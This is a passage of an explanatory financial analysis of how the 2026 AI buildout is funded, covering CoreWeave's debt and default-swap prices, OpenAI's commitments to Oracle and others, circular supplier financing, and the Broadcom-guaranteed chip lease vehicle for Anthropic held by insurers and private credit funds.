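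The amount is also small for a company of CoreWeave's size. If $6.3 billion is the most that Nvidia would pay, it would pay just under $1 billion a year over the life of the deal. CoreWeave's net interest was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $3.4 billion. Nvidia's money could cover a modest gap between customers, but it could not replace Microsoft's payments for long.

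Nvidia's promise also carries wrong-way risk, as does Broadcom's guarantee of the chips that Anthropic leases. CoreWeave would have the most unsold capacity when demand for AI computing was weak, which is also when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips. Nvidia could probably still afford $6.3 billion, but it would be less able to make similar promises to other struggling customers.

### Growth that depends on new borrowing

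CoreWeave's business and its interest payments are both growing very fast. The third-quarter figures below come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from CoreWeave's own results.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Net interest | $0.64 billion | $0.85 billion |
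| Net loss | $0.63 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Backlog at end of quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave's backlog is almost four times its mid-2026 debt, but the company gets the money only if it delivers the computing power, and it has yet to build much of the capacity. It plans capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from an increase in customers' advance payments, and it spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment. It also had $7.5 billion of debt to repay within twelve months. It therefore depends on lenders and shareholders to keep providing money.

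In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts, so they usually get paid after secured lenders. One analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave can still sell shares or borrow against chips, as it did with a $3.1 billion loan in the second quarter.

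CoreWeave could also stop expanding. Continued payments from its existing customers would gradually reduce the chip-backed loans. This would suit the secured lenders much better than the unsecured ones. The unsecured lenders rely on what is left after the subsidiaries make their loan payments, and CoreWeave would still owe rent on data centres it had agreed to lease. At the end of 2025, it had signed at least $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

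### What the price of default insurance implies

Investors quickly changed their minds about CoreWeave. In June 2026, Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave, sold bonds at 7% interest, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, 2026). CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds, also issued in June, yielded 9.675% at issue. By mid-October, during the wider fall in AI shares, they yielded about 15% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026).

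The same worry shows in the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites an S&P Global analyst who regards a price of 10% a year as a general sign of distress. The price of swaps on CoreWeave's debt passed that level in October, and Furman put it at about 12% in late November.

To see what this implies, suppose that an investor insures $100 of CoreWeave's debt for $12 a year. If CoreWeave defaults and lenders recover 40% of what it owes them, the insurer pays the other $60. The insurer breaks even if the yearly chance of default, multiplied by $60, equals $12:

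Yearly chance of default ≈ price ÷ (1 − recovery) = 12% ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 20%

At 20% a year, the chance of a default within five years would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The true chance is probably lower, because insurers charge more than their expected losses in return for taking the risk, especially since a default by CoreWeave would probably come when their other AI investments were also losing money. If $4 of the $12 were payment for bearing that risk, only $8 would cover expected losses, and the implied chance would fall to 13%. Some buyers may also use CoreWeave insurance to protect themselves against a broader AI bust, which would raise its price even if CoreWeave were no riskier.

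The 40% recovery is also a guess. CoreWeave has pledged many of its chips and contracts to secured lenders, so unsecured lenders might recover less. If they recovered only 20%, each default would cost the insurer more, so the same 12% price would imply a lower chance of default, 15% before any allowance for the insurer's profit.

Furman takes some comfort from the high yields, because investors who demand 15% know that they might lose money, unlike the buyers of top-rated mortgage securities before 2008. He compares such loans to investments in shares.

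This comfort applies mainly to people who buy the bonds now. Someone who bought them in June still receives interest of about 9.6% but has already lost money on paper. At a yield of 15%, a bond with that interest rate and five years left sells for about 82 cents on the dollar. High yields also make trouble more likely for CoreWeave, since borrowing another $10 billion at 15% would cost $1.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than at June's rate.

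The effect on a diversified investor can still be small. Schmedders gives the example of the Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund, which held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million in August, a little over 1.6% of its portfolio. An 18% fall in their price would cost the fund about 0.3% of its value, and it would lose less than 2% even if the bonds became worthless.

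## OpenAI's purchase commitments: suppliers that finance their customer

OpenAI rents computing power from CoreWeave, but it has promised far more money to larger suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a newsletter's tally of computing contracts, puts OpenAI's total commitments at $730.4 billion, nearly fifteen times its current yearly revenue. To pay for them, OpenAI needs very fast growth, a lot of new money from investors, or both. Some of its investors are also its suppliers.

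### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

| Supplier | Size of contract | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| Amazon (apparently) | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Partly |

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so AIStockWire pieced these figures together from suppliers' filings and company announcements. They are face values and include some upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. The Amazon figure is the total minus the other contracts.

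OpenAI's deals with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD involve shares as well as chips. In 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By early 2026, the planned investment had shrunk to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI agreed to become one of AMD's biggest shareholders.

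OpenAI's total spending plans have grown even as Nvidia's investment shrank. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may be due to a change of definition, because the later figure also covers infrastructure.

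### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year over five years.

In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, which would require growth of 77% a year. At that steady rate, revenue would total about $760 billion over 2026–2030, less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing and infrastructure alone. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over the same period. Its partners would cover some of the building costs.

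OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, which leaves about $233 billion of the forecast for the following four years. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Even if all of that is cash and revenue grows as planned, OpenAI still has to raise about $100 billion. If revenue fell 20% short of the steady path every year from 2027 and costs stayed the same, it would need another $145 billion. It is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, after lowering the amount and the valuation it was asking for.

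At the 2026 rate, though, $130 billion would last OpenAI almost three years. Two flat months also don't prove that growth has ended. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The danger is greatest for suppliers that are spending now and expect OpenAI to pay them in 2028 or later.

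### How Oracle borrows to build for OpenAI

Oracle is the most exposed of these suppliers. Its backlog was $664 billion at the end of August, about ten times its yearly revenue. OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the backlog.

Oracle has to lease data centres and fill them with chips before it can charge OpenAI for using them. In the year to May 2026, its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash, but spending on new equipment left its free cash flow at minus $23.7 billion. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a Chinese market report, puts Oracle's debt at $125 billion and its leases on data centres not yet in use at $288 billion. Together these are about six times Oracle's yearly revenue.

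The money comes from several sources. In February 2026, Oracle announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion from bonds and shares, and raised $30 billion within days. It raised another $20 billion in November. Oracle also uses vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to a customer or let it pay later, and lenders have made separate loans for particular sites, such as $18 billion for its Jupiter data centre in New Mexico. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a very hostile analysis of the company, describes OpenAI as in effect renting Oracle's investment-grade credit rating. That description is fair, and the arrangement leaves Oracle with the risk that OpenAI doesn't pay.

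Investors now charge much more for that risk. According to Furman, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% a year in late November 2026, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. On 4 December, the cost reached a record 3.85% after news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, and Oracle's shares fell 7.8%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

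By the same method as for CoreWeave, which assumes that lenders would recover 40%, a price of 3.85% implies a 6.4% chance that Oracle defaults each year, or about 28% over five years. As with CoreWeave, the true chance is probably lower. OpenAI has no listed shares, so some investors may be buying insurance against an Oracle default to bet against OpenAI.

Oracle's own borrowing explains much of the increase over the year. It has taken on more debt while spending more than it earns, and S&P's downgrade in July left it one step from losing its investment-grade rating. Another cut would force some funds to sell Oracle's bonds because they are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. The jump on 4 December shows that investors also treat bad news about OpenAI as bad news about Oracle's debt.

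Oracle replies that it has secured all the funding for the OpenAI contract and expects positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 financial year, according to a statement quoted by Dina (2026) in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. If so, today's high borrowing costs will do it little harm, since it won't have to borrow much more for this project. Its newer contracts are also safer, because in most of the large AI contracts it signed in the first half of 2026, the customer either paid for the chips in advance or supplied them.

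Even if Oracle is fully funded, OpenAI might not pay it. Oracle is aiming for free cash flow of more than $30 billion in its 2029 financial year. If OpenAI were due to pay the average $60 billion that year and paid only half, the missing $30 billion would wipe out nearly all of that cash flow, unless Oracle could rent the computers to someone else or cut its costs. Data centre leases also often run much longer than OpenAI's five-year contract, so Oracle could still owe rent after the contract ended.

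### How common circular financing is

The JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest calls the AI boom a "vendor-financing circle", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s network of deals is propping up the AI boom* (2025). The most careful attempt to measure circular financing is BIS Bulletin 137, by Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), *Circular relationships among AI firms*. They call an investment by one AI firm in another circular if the two firms also traded at any time in 2021–2025. This can happen in three ways:

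- A supplier invests in its customer, as Nvidia did with OpenAI. This accounts for 64% of the circular relationships.
- A customer invests in its supplier, as OpenAI would by becoming a large shareholder in AMD.
- The two firms sell to each other, and one invests in the other. For example, a cloud company might own part of an AI developer, rent computers to it and buy its models.

By this definition, Oracle's contract with OpenAI would be circular only if one of them had also invested in the other.

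Frost and colleagues studied 1,246 AI firms, from chipmakers to companies that sell AI applications. They took the firms' debt and equity investments from PitchBook and their trading links from FactSet, then checked by hand for missing connections. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms. Other AI firms supplied 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms. Only 16.1% of the deals between AI firms were circular, meaning that the two firms also traded with each other, but these deals made up 46.4% of the value. The average circular deal was therefore about 4.5 times as large as the average non-circular deal between AI firms.

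Multiplying the two value shares (0.552 × 0.464) suggests that circular deals supplied about a quarter of the money invested in AI firms. This estimate is probably too high. PitchBook gives the size of a whole funding round but not how much each investor put in, so if Nvidia contributed $1 billion to a $10 billion round, the full $10 billion counts as circular. A deal also counts as circular even if the only purchase was small and made years before the investment.

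The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined fewer deals but also counted the purchases customers had promised. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that 14 deals since 2023 combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. According to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026), the investors, led by hyperscalers, put the equity into financially weaker AI firms, which owe about $320 billion of the debt.

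The weaker firms therefore received about $620 billion in equity and loans, or 44% of what they promised to spend. They must raise the other $780 billion from their own customers or new investors, and also repay the $320 billion in loans. That means $1.1 trillion of the $1.4 trillion has to come from outside these deals, before interest and other costs. The IMF's sample includes only circular deals, so it can't show how common they are, but it does show how much the suppliers' expected revenue depends on a few customers that don't yet earn enough to pay.

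### A circular deal in numbers

In this invented example, a chipmaker pays $10 billion for 10% of an AI developer, valuing it at $100 billion. The developer spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. It expects to earn $5 billion a year from selling AI services that run on these chips.

The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as revenue, reports $6 billion of profit, and still owns a tenth of the developer. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $4 billion to make for shares priced at $10 billion. If investors treat the deal as a one-off, it should add about $6 billion to the chipmaker's value. But if they expect the developer to buy as many chips every year, and value the chipmaker at 20 times its yearly profit, the deal adds $120 billion.

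Now suppose the services bring in only $3 billion. The developer cuts its yearly chip orders from $10 billion to $2 billion, and its value falls to $40 billion.

| $ billion | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly revenue from the services | 5 (expected) | 3 |
| Developer's value | 100 | 40 |
| Chipmaker's yearly revenue from the developer | 10 | 2 |
| Chipmaker's yearly profit on those sales | 6 | 1.2 |
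| Value of those sales at 20 times profit | 120 | 24 |
| Value of the chipmaker's 10% stake | 10 | 4 |

The chipmaker's shareholders lose $102 billion, more than ten times what the chipmaker invested, even though nobody has missed a payment. The chipmaker's remaining stake is worth as much as the chips cost to make, so in cash terms it has roughly broken even on the original deal.

Debt would make this much more dangerous. Suppose instead that a cloud company buys the $10 billion of chips and rents them to the developer for $3 billion a year. It borrows $8 billion of the price on the same terms as in the CoreWeave example, so it owes its lenders $2.1 billion a year. If the developer pays only half its rent, the cloud company receives $1.5 billion, which is $0.6 billion less than it owes each year, before paying for electricity. It must find another tenant, use its other income or default.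 Oracle and CoreWeave are in this middle position in the real buildout, so a spending cut by OpenAI would threaten their lenders more than Nvidia's.

### Is the demand real?

Frost and colleagues give several ordinary reasons for suppliers and customers to finance each other, although the usual criticism of circular financing is that suppliers are paying for their own sales. A supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the business is growing, so it may judge the risk of investing better than a bank could. A customer may finance its supplier to secure scarce inputs, which would be sensible when computing power is hard to get. An analyst quoted by DW defends the deals as a way for companies to reach more customers and rejects the charge of "financial engineering".

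The amounts also suggest that suppliers are not creating the demand themselves. Nvidia's $30 billion stake equals about 4% of the value of OpenAI's signed contracts, and OpenAI's $50 billion in annual revenue comes from people and businesses that use its products. In the late 1990s, by contrast, internet startups often bought advertising from each other to make their growth look faster, according to Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School, quoted in Asia Times. Carvao accepts that today's AI firms have real products and customers but says their spending is growing faster than their income.

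A supplier's willingness to invest is still weak evidence that its customer is sound. In the example, the chipmaker breaks even if its stake loses 60% of its value, while an outside investor who paid the same price would lose $6 billion. This makes it cheap for a supplier with high profit margins to support a doubtful customer, as the telephone equipment maker Lucent did before the telecoms crash of 2000–2002.

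However, this financing is cheap for the supplier only if it has chips to spare. During a shortage, the chipmaker could have sold the same chips to another buyer for $10 billion in cash, so accepting shares instead is a gamble on the customer. During a glut, it might not have sold them at all. Supplier financing is therefore more worrying if it grows as the shortage ends. So far, the best-known example has shrunk instead, with Nvidia investing less than a third of the $100 billion it first discussed.

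Growth in spending by OpenAI's own customers is the better test of demand, so the company's flat revenue since September is a stronger warning than the circular deals.

### What outsiders cannot see

In the example, the deal added either $6 billion or $120 billion to the chipmaker's value, depending on whether investors expected the orders to continue. To judge that, investors would need to know how much of the customer's spending came from the supplier and whether the customer could cancel, but they often can't find out. The BIS annual report warned that the terms of circular deals are "typically poorly disclosed" and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according to Fortune (2026). The cancellation terms of $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts are not public.

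Reporting rules do little to show how much a supplier depends on one customer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that American rules judge a customer's importance by its share of one year's revenue, with a threshold of 10%. A customer that has promised $300 billion over many years may account for little of this year's revenue. Companies can also often describe a large customer without naming it. In June 2025, Oracle announced a contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year but did not identify the customer (Cape Fear Advisors, *Oracle, Adding It Up*).

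Published backlog figures vary in quality. SB Energy, a SoftBank company building data centres for OpenAI, reported a backlog of about $439 billion in September 2026, more than 2,000 times its 2025 revenue. It expected only about $1 billion of that within two years and called the total a "hypothetical estimate".

Even OpenAI's current revenue has confused investors. In early October, OpenAI told them that its revenue was approaching $50 billion a year, after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated for several weeks. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts sales made through cloud companies in its revenue.

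### Many investments, one customer

When that news came out on 8 October, shares in CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 6%, AMD and Broadcom 5%, and Nvidia 3% during the day. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's growth had stalled, CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%, although Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Nvidia shares, Oracle bonds and CoreWeave loans would all lose value if OpenAI cut its orders.

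Circular financing increases this common exposure. A supplier that owns part of its customer loses both sales and the value of its stake when the customer gets into trouble, just as the supplier's own lenders are becoming nervous. The IMF calls this wrong-way risk. Vamvakidis and Wu add that the debt in these deals would also lose value if the firms receiving the money got into trouble. But the common exposure would exist without circular financing, since Oracle would be in serious trouble without OpenAI's payments even if no supplier had invested in OpenAI.

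Trouble at OpenAI could benefit its competitors. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat on 4 December while those of OpenAI's suppliers fell, which suggests that investors did not see the news as a sign of weaker demand for AI. If OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power and might rent some of what Oracle had built. Customers who moved to Google would help Oracle less, because Google runs many of its own data centres.

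The suppliers have few other customers as large as OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts that AIStockWire counted, while Microsoft, the next largest buyer, accounts for less than 5%. If Anthropic took over OpenAI's unused computers, repaying more of the suppliers' debt would depend on Anthropic alone.

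## Anthropic's leased chips: insurers and private credit funds as lenders

Anthropic also relies on money that other companies borrow. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led a group of lenders that agreed to finance about $35 billion of AI chips for Anthropic to use. The chips are TPUs, which Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. A special-purpose vehicle borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised most of the lenders to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the vehicle owes. One of the lenders is a life insurer that invests people's retirement savings, so losses could reach savers who never chose to invest in AI.

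### Senior and junior notes

The vehicle is borrowing $34.5 billion by selling three kinds of notes, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). InforCapital names some of the buyers.

| Notes | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom's promise? | Known buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Banks |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions, including the insurer Athene |
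| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Not disclosed |

If money runs short, the vehicle repays the senior notes before the junior ones, and the owner loses its money before either group of noteholders does. 李's Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, identifies the owner as Apollo's lending arm Atlas SP, which put in $800 million. That is only 2.3% of the total, compared with about 10% at Hyperion. Chips lose far more than 2.3% of their value in a year, so the lenders need Anthropic's rent to pay down the debt at least as fast as the chips lose value.

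The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment they could claim. Broadcom's possible bill grows with each delivery and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the maximum at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes. The difference is probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the last chips arrive.

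As a simplified example, suppose the vehicle buys all the chips at once for $35.3 billion, pays 5.75% on all the senior notes, and repays every note in equal yearly payments over five years. Suppose also that the chips lose the same amount of value every year, as in the CoreWeave example. Anthropic's rent would have to cover about $8.2 billion a year. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, the vehicle would still owe $19.0 billion on the senior notes and $2.9 billion on the junior notes.

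| Useful life of the chips ($ billion) | Sale price | Broadcom pays | Senior holders receive (owed 19.0) | Junior holders receive (owed 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 23.5 | 0 | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 21.2 | 0 | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 years | 17.7 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 11.8 | 7.2 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 3 years, and Broadcom cannot pay | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 |

The junior holders lose about a quarter of what they are owed if the chips last five years, and all of it if the chips last four. The senior holders lose money only if Broadcom fails too, and then they lose 38%.

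A real sale might bring in less, because few companies other than Google and Anthropic run TPUs on a large scale. Broadcom could avoid a sale by taking over the lease and finding another user, most obviously Google. Epoch AI counts another $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack rents for Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses there if Fluidstack stops paying. If Google had to support those data centres, it might also want to use the chips inside them.

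Anthropic can easily afford this rent today. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October, before its share sale, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A default is therefore most likely after a few years of disappointing revenue, when many of those bills fall due.

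### Wrong-way risk in Broadcom's promise

Senior holders lose money only if two companies fail, which sounds very safe. How safe it is depends on whether the two failures are connected:

Chance that both fail = chance that Anthropic defaults × chance that Broadcom fails if Anthropic has defaulted

Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of defaulting over five years and Broadcom has a 2% chance of failing. If these risks were independent, the chance of both happening would be 0.2%. But the events that would bankrupt Anthropic, such as a collapse in demand for AI, would also hurt Broadcom. If Broadcom's chance of failing rose to 10% after an Anthropic default, the chance of both would be 1%, five times as high. Lenders who judge each company separately will miss this difference of 0.8 percentage points, which is called wrong-way risk.

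*Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom has also promised its suppliers $128 billion, which it must pay even if its customers cancel. Nearly all of this is due in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, mainly for goods it will turn into products. In an AI bust, these purchases could cost Broadcom far more than the $7.2 billion it pays in the worst case in the table.

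However, Broadcom has a lot of money to pay with. It had $13.7 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter, according to Broadcom (2026). Its business software earned $5.6 billion of operating profit in the spring quarter, before costs, such as shares given to staff, that Broadcom doesn't assign to either its software or its chip business. At that rate, software profits would cover the $7.2 billion in about four months, even if the chip business earned nothing.

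Junior holders earn 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 holders. Epoch AI regards this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 holders also get repaid first. On $30 billion of senior notes, the promise would save at most about $825 million a year in interest, which lowers Anthropic's rent and helps Broadcom sell chips.

### The comparison with the bond insurers

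In his Chicago Booth article, Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of 2008, which promised to pay investors if a bond's issuer did not. They first guaranteed safe bonds from American cities, then also securities backed by risky mortgages. The largest had guaranteed roughly $100 of bonds for every dollar of their own capital. When the mortgages went bad, the insurers lost their top credit ratings, and the bonds that depended on their guarantees lost those ratings too.

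Broadcom is in a much stronger position than the bond insurers were, because it has large profits from other business, while they had little income apart from their guarantees and investments. But its promises are growing fast. In October 2026, Blackstone and three banks announced a second vehicle, with $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will start to receive in 2027. Broadcom agrees to support an amount equal to the vehicle's senior debt, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story, puts that debt at about $43.5 billion. Together, Broadcom's two promises could reach $72.5 billion, or about 16 months of its free cash flow at the recent rate.

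That is affordable, but Apollo (2026) announced the June deal, which paid for slightly more than one gigawatt of computing, as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If each gigawatt came with another $29 billion promise, the total would approach $580 billion, more than ten years of Broadcom's free cash flow. The real figure would be lower, because Anthropic would pay off the early debt while later deals were starting. Lenders are also relying less on Broadcom, which supports 69% of the October financing, down from 85% in June. Even so, the rating agency Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it made several such deals quickly.

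Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of a $125.2 billion chip lease, through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not have to pay the interest in cash, because Broadcom would add it to the debt. If nobody converted a $10 billion note, Anthropic would owe about $15.4 billion on it after five years.

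If the lease covers the chips in the October deal, Broadcom could be lending Anthropic the rent that repays lenders Broadcom has guaranteed. Each payment would reduce those lenders' risk. It would also reduce what Broadcom might owe under the guarantee, which it might never have to honor, but Broadcom would have lent that money to Anthropic and could lose it if Anthropic didn't repay. The loan would also be of limited use in an emergency. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some defaults could make much of its rent due at once, and that it could use only part of the $42 billion to pay it.

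Hepp is right that Broadcom's promise would be weakest when lenders needed it. But Broadcom would have to sign many more of these deals before its promises were as weak as the bond insurers' were.

### How annuities pay for chips

Athene, which bought some of the A2 notes, is Apollo's life insurance business. It sells annuities, contracts in which a saver pays the insurer money and the insurer promises interest or a regular income. This money suits long loans because most savers leave it there for years.

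This invented example shows why insurers like private credit. For every $100 of investments, an insurer owes $92 to savers and has $8 of its own capital. It has promised savers 5% a year, or $4.60. If its investments earn 4.5%, it loses 10 cents. If they earn 5.75%, like the A2 notes, it keeps $1.15 before expenses, a return of 14% on its capital.

Because the insurer's capital is thin, a small loss on its investments can also use up a large share of it. Suppose that 5% of the insurer's investments are senior chip notes, and they lose 38%, as in the worst row of the table. The insurer would lose 1.9% of its investments, which is almost a quarter of its capital. It would survive this loss, though perhaps not if its other AI investments failed too. In March 2026, BIS economists quoted by Insurance Journal warned that off-balance-sheet vehicles were increasing insurers' exposure to hyperscalers.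 An insurer could therefore own both chip notes and bonds like Hyperion's.

Apollo arranged the loan, owns the vehicle through Atlas SP, and manages the savings that Athene invested in it. Apollo earns more when it makes more loans, which could tempt it to give Athene too many. But it also owns Athene and would share its losses. According to Quartz (2026), outside investors took about half of the debt, which suggests that the terms weren't attractive only to Apollo.

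How much capital an insurer must hold against a note depends on the note's credit rating. According to 李, the senior notes have private ratings in the middle of investment grade. A rating agency shares a private rating only with the borrower and its investors, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. If the rating is too generous, the insurer will hold too little capital for the risk. Under American rules, the basic capital charge is about 1.5% for a bond in the middle of the BBB category, the lowest in investment grade, and about 4.5% for one in the middle of BB, the next category down. The senior notes' ratings depend heavily on Broadcom's, so a downgrade of Broadcom could force insurers to find more capital even if Anthropic was paying its rent on time.

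Offshore reinsurance can further reduce the capital held against annuities. An American insurer pays a reinsurer, often in Bermuda and sometimes part of the same group, to take over some of its promises to savers, and local rules can allow the reinsurer to hold less capital against them. With $5 of capital instead of $8, the insurer in the example would lose 38% of its capital on the chip notes rather than 24%. The American insurer usually still owes savers their money if the reinsurer fails, but its supervisor has to rely partly on a foreign supervisor to spot trouble at the reinsurer.

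Savers have good reasons to wait even if they hear bad news. Most annuities charge a fee for early withdrawal, often several percent in the first years, and state guarantee schemes typically protect up to $250,000 per person. A saver who feared a 2% loss wouldn't pay a 7% fee to avoid it. Savers could still withdraw in large numbers if their fee periods had ended, if other insurers offered much better rates, or if they doubted they would get their money back. In 1991, California's insurance regulator took over Executive Life, which had invested heavily in low-rated bonds, after worried customers began withdrawing their savings.

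As an insurer's capital falls, American supervisors first require a plan to restore it and can eventually take over the company. They can also suspend withdrawals, which stops a fire sale but leaves savers without access to their money.

### Funds that let investors withdraw

Business development companies (BDCs), which make many private credit loans, are often open to ordinary investors. Some BDCs have shares that trade on a stock exchange, so investors who want to leave sell to other investors and the fund doesn't have to cash them out. Other BDCs buy back shares at intervals, usually up to 5% of the total each quarter. If investors ask to sell 15%, each sells about a third of what they asked to and has to try again next quarter for the rest. Investors who expect this may ask to sell more than they want to, so redemption requests can overstate how much money investors want to withdraw.

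Heavy requests in 2026 have tested these limits, which the funds were still applying in November.

Suppose a fund has $100 of loans, paid for with $50 of debt and $50 from its investors, which is about the average mix for BDCs. It buys back 5% of its shares every quarter for a year with money borrowed on its bank credit lines.

| After one year | Debt | Investors' capital | Debt per dollar of capital |
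|---|---|---|---|
| The loans keep their value | $59.3 | $40.7 | $1.46 |
| The loans lose 10% before the first withdrawal | $57.4 | $32.6 | $1.76 |

American law generally prevents BDCs from borrowing more than $2 for every dollar of capital, and banks may set stricter limits. The second fund is already getting close. It could instead use loan repayments to pay departing investors, but then it would have less to lend. The limits on withdrawals protect it from a sudden run, but steady withdrawals could still leave it short of cash if its banks won't lend it more.

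The withdrawals may reflect fear about loans to software companies rather than data centres. Private credit lenders of all kinds had lent more than $500 billion to software companies by the end of 2025, according to Hepp. The BIS bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* found no damage so far to BDCs' software loans, which are a fifth of their lending. It also found that neither the BDCs nor their shareholders were demanding a higher return for the risk that AI will take the software companies' customers. A few large BDCs lend to many of the same borrowers, according to the bulletin, so the same failing software companies could hurt several funds at once.

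A BDC that lost 30% on its software loans would lose 6% of its total lending, or 12% of its capital if it had a dollar of debt for every dollar of capital. The BDC would be hurt but would survive. According to the bulletin, low leverage and claims on borrowers' assets should limit how far the losses spread.

Software and data centre loans usually do badly for opposite reasons, but some events could hurt both. Hepp recounts that in July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that nearly matched the leading American systems. Good free models could take customers from software companies and lower the prices Anthropic can charge, making it harder for Anthropic to pay its rent. Investors who withdraw from a fund because they are worried about software also take out money that might have financed data centres.

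### Which lenders can wait?

| Lender | Why it can wait | What could force it to act |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurer | Savers pay a fee to leave early | A downgrade that raises its capital requirement, or mass withdrawals |
| Private credit fund with a fixed life | Investors have to stay until the loans end | Banks demanding repayment of its credit lines |
| BDC with quarterly withdrawals | It can limit how much it pays out | Legal and bank limits on its borrowing |
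| Bond fund | It has some cash in reserve | Investors who can withdraw any day |

Most of the chip debt seems to belong to lenders that don't need to sell quickly and would gain little by doing so, because private notes have few buyers. Hepp therefore expects losses to appear gradually, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations. He thinks the junior investors, mainly private credit funds and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, would bear most of the permanent losses, which he estimates at $60–140 billion in a severe fall.

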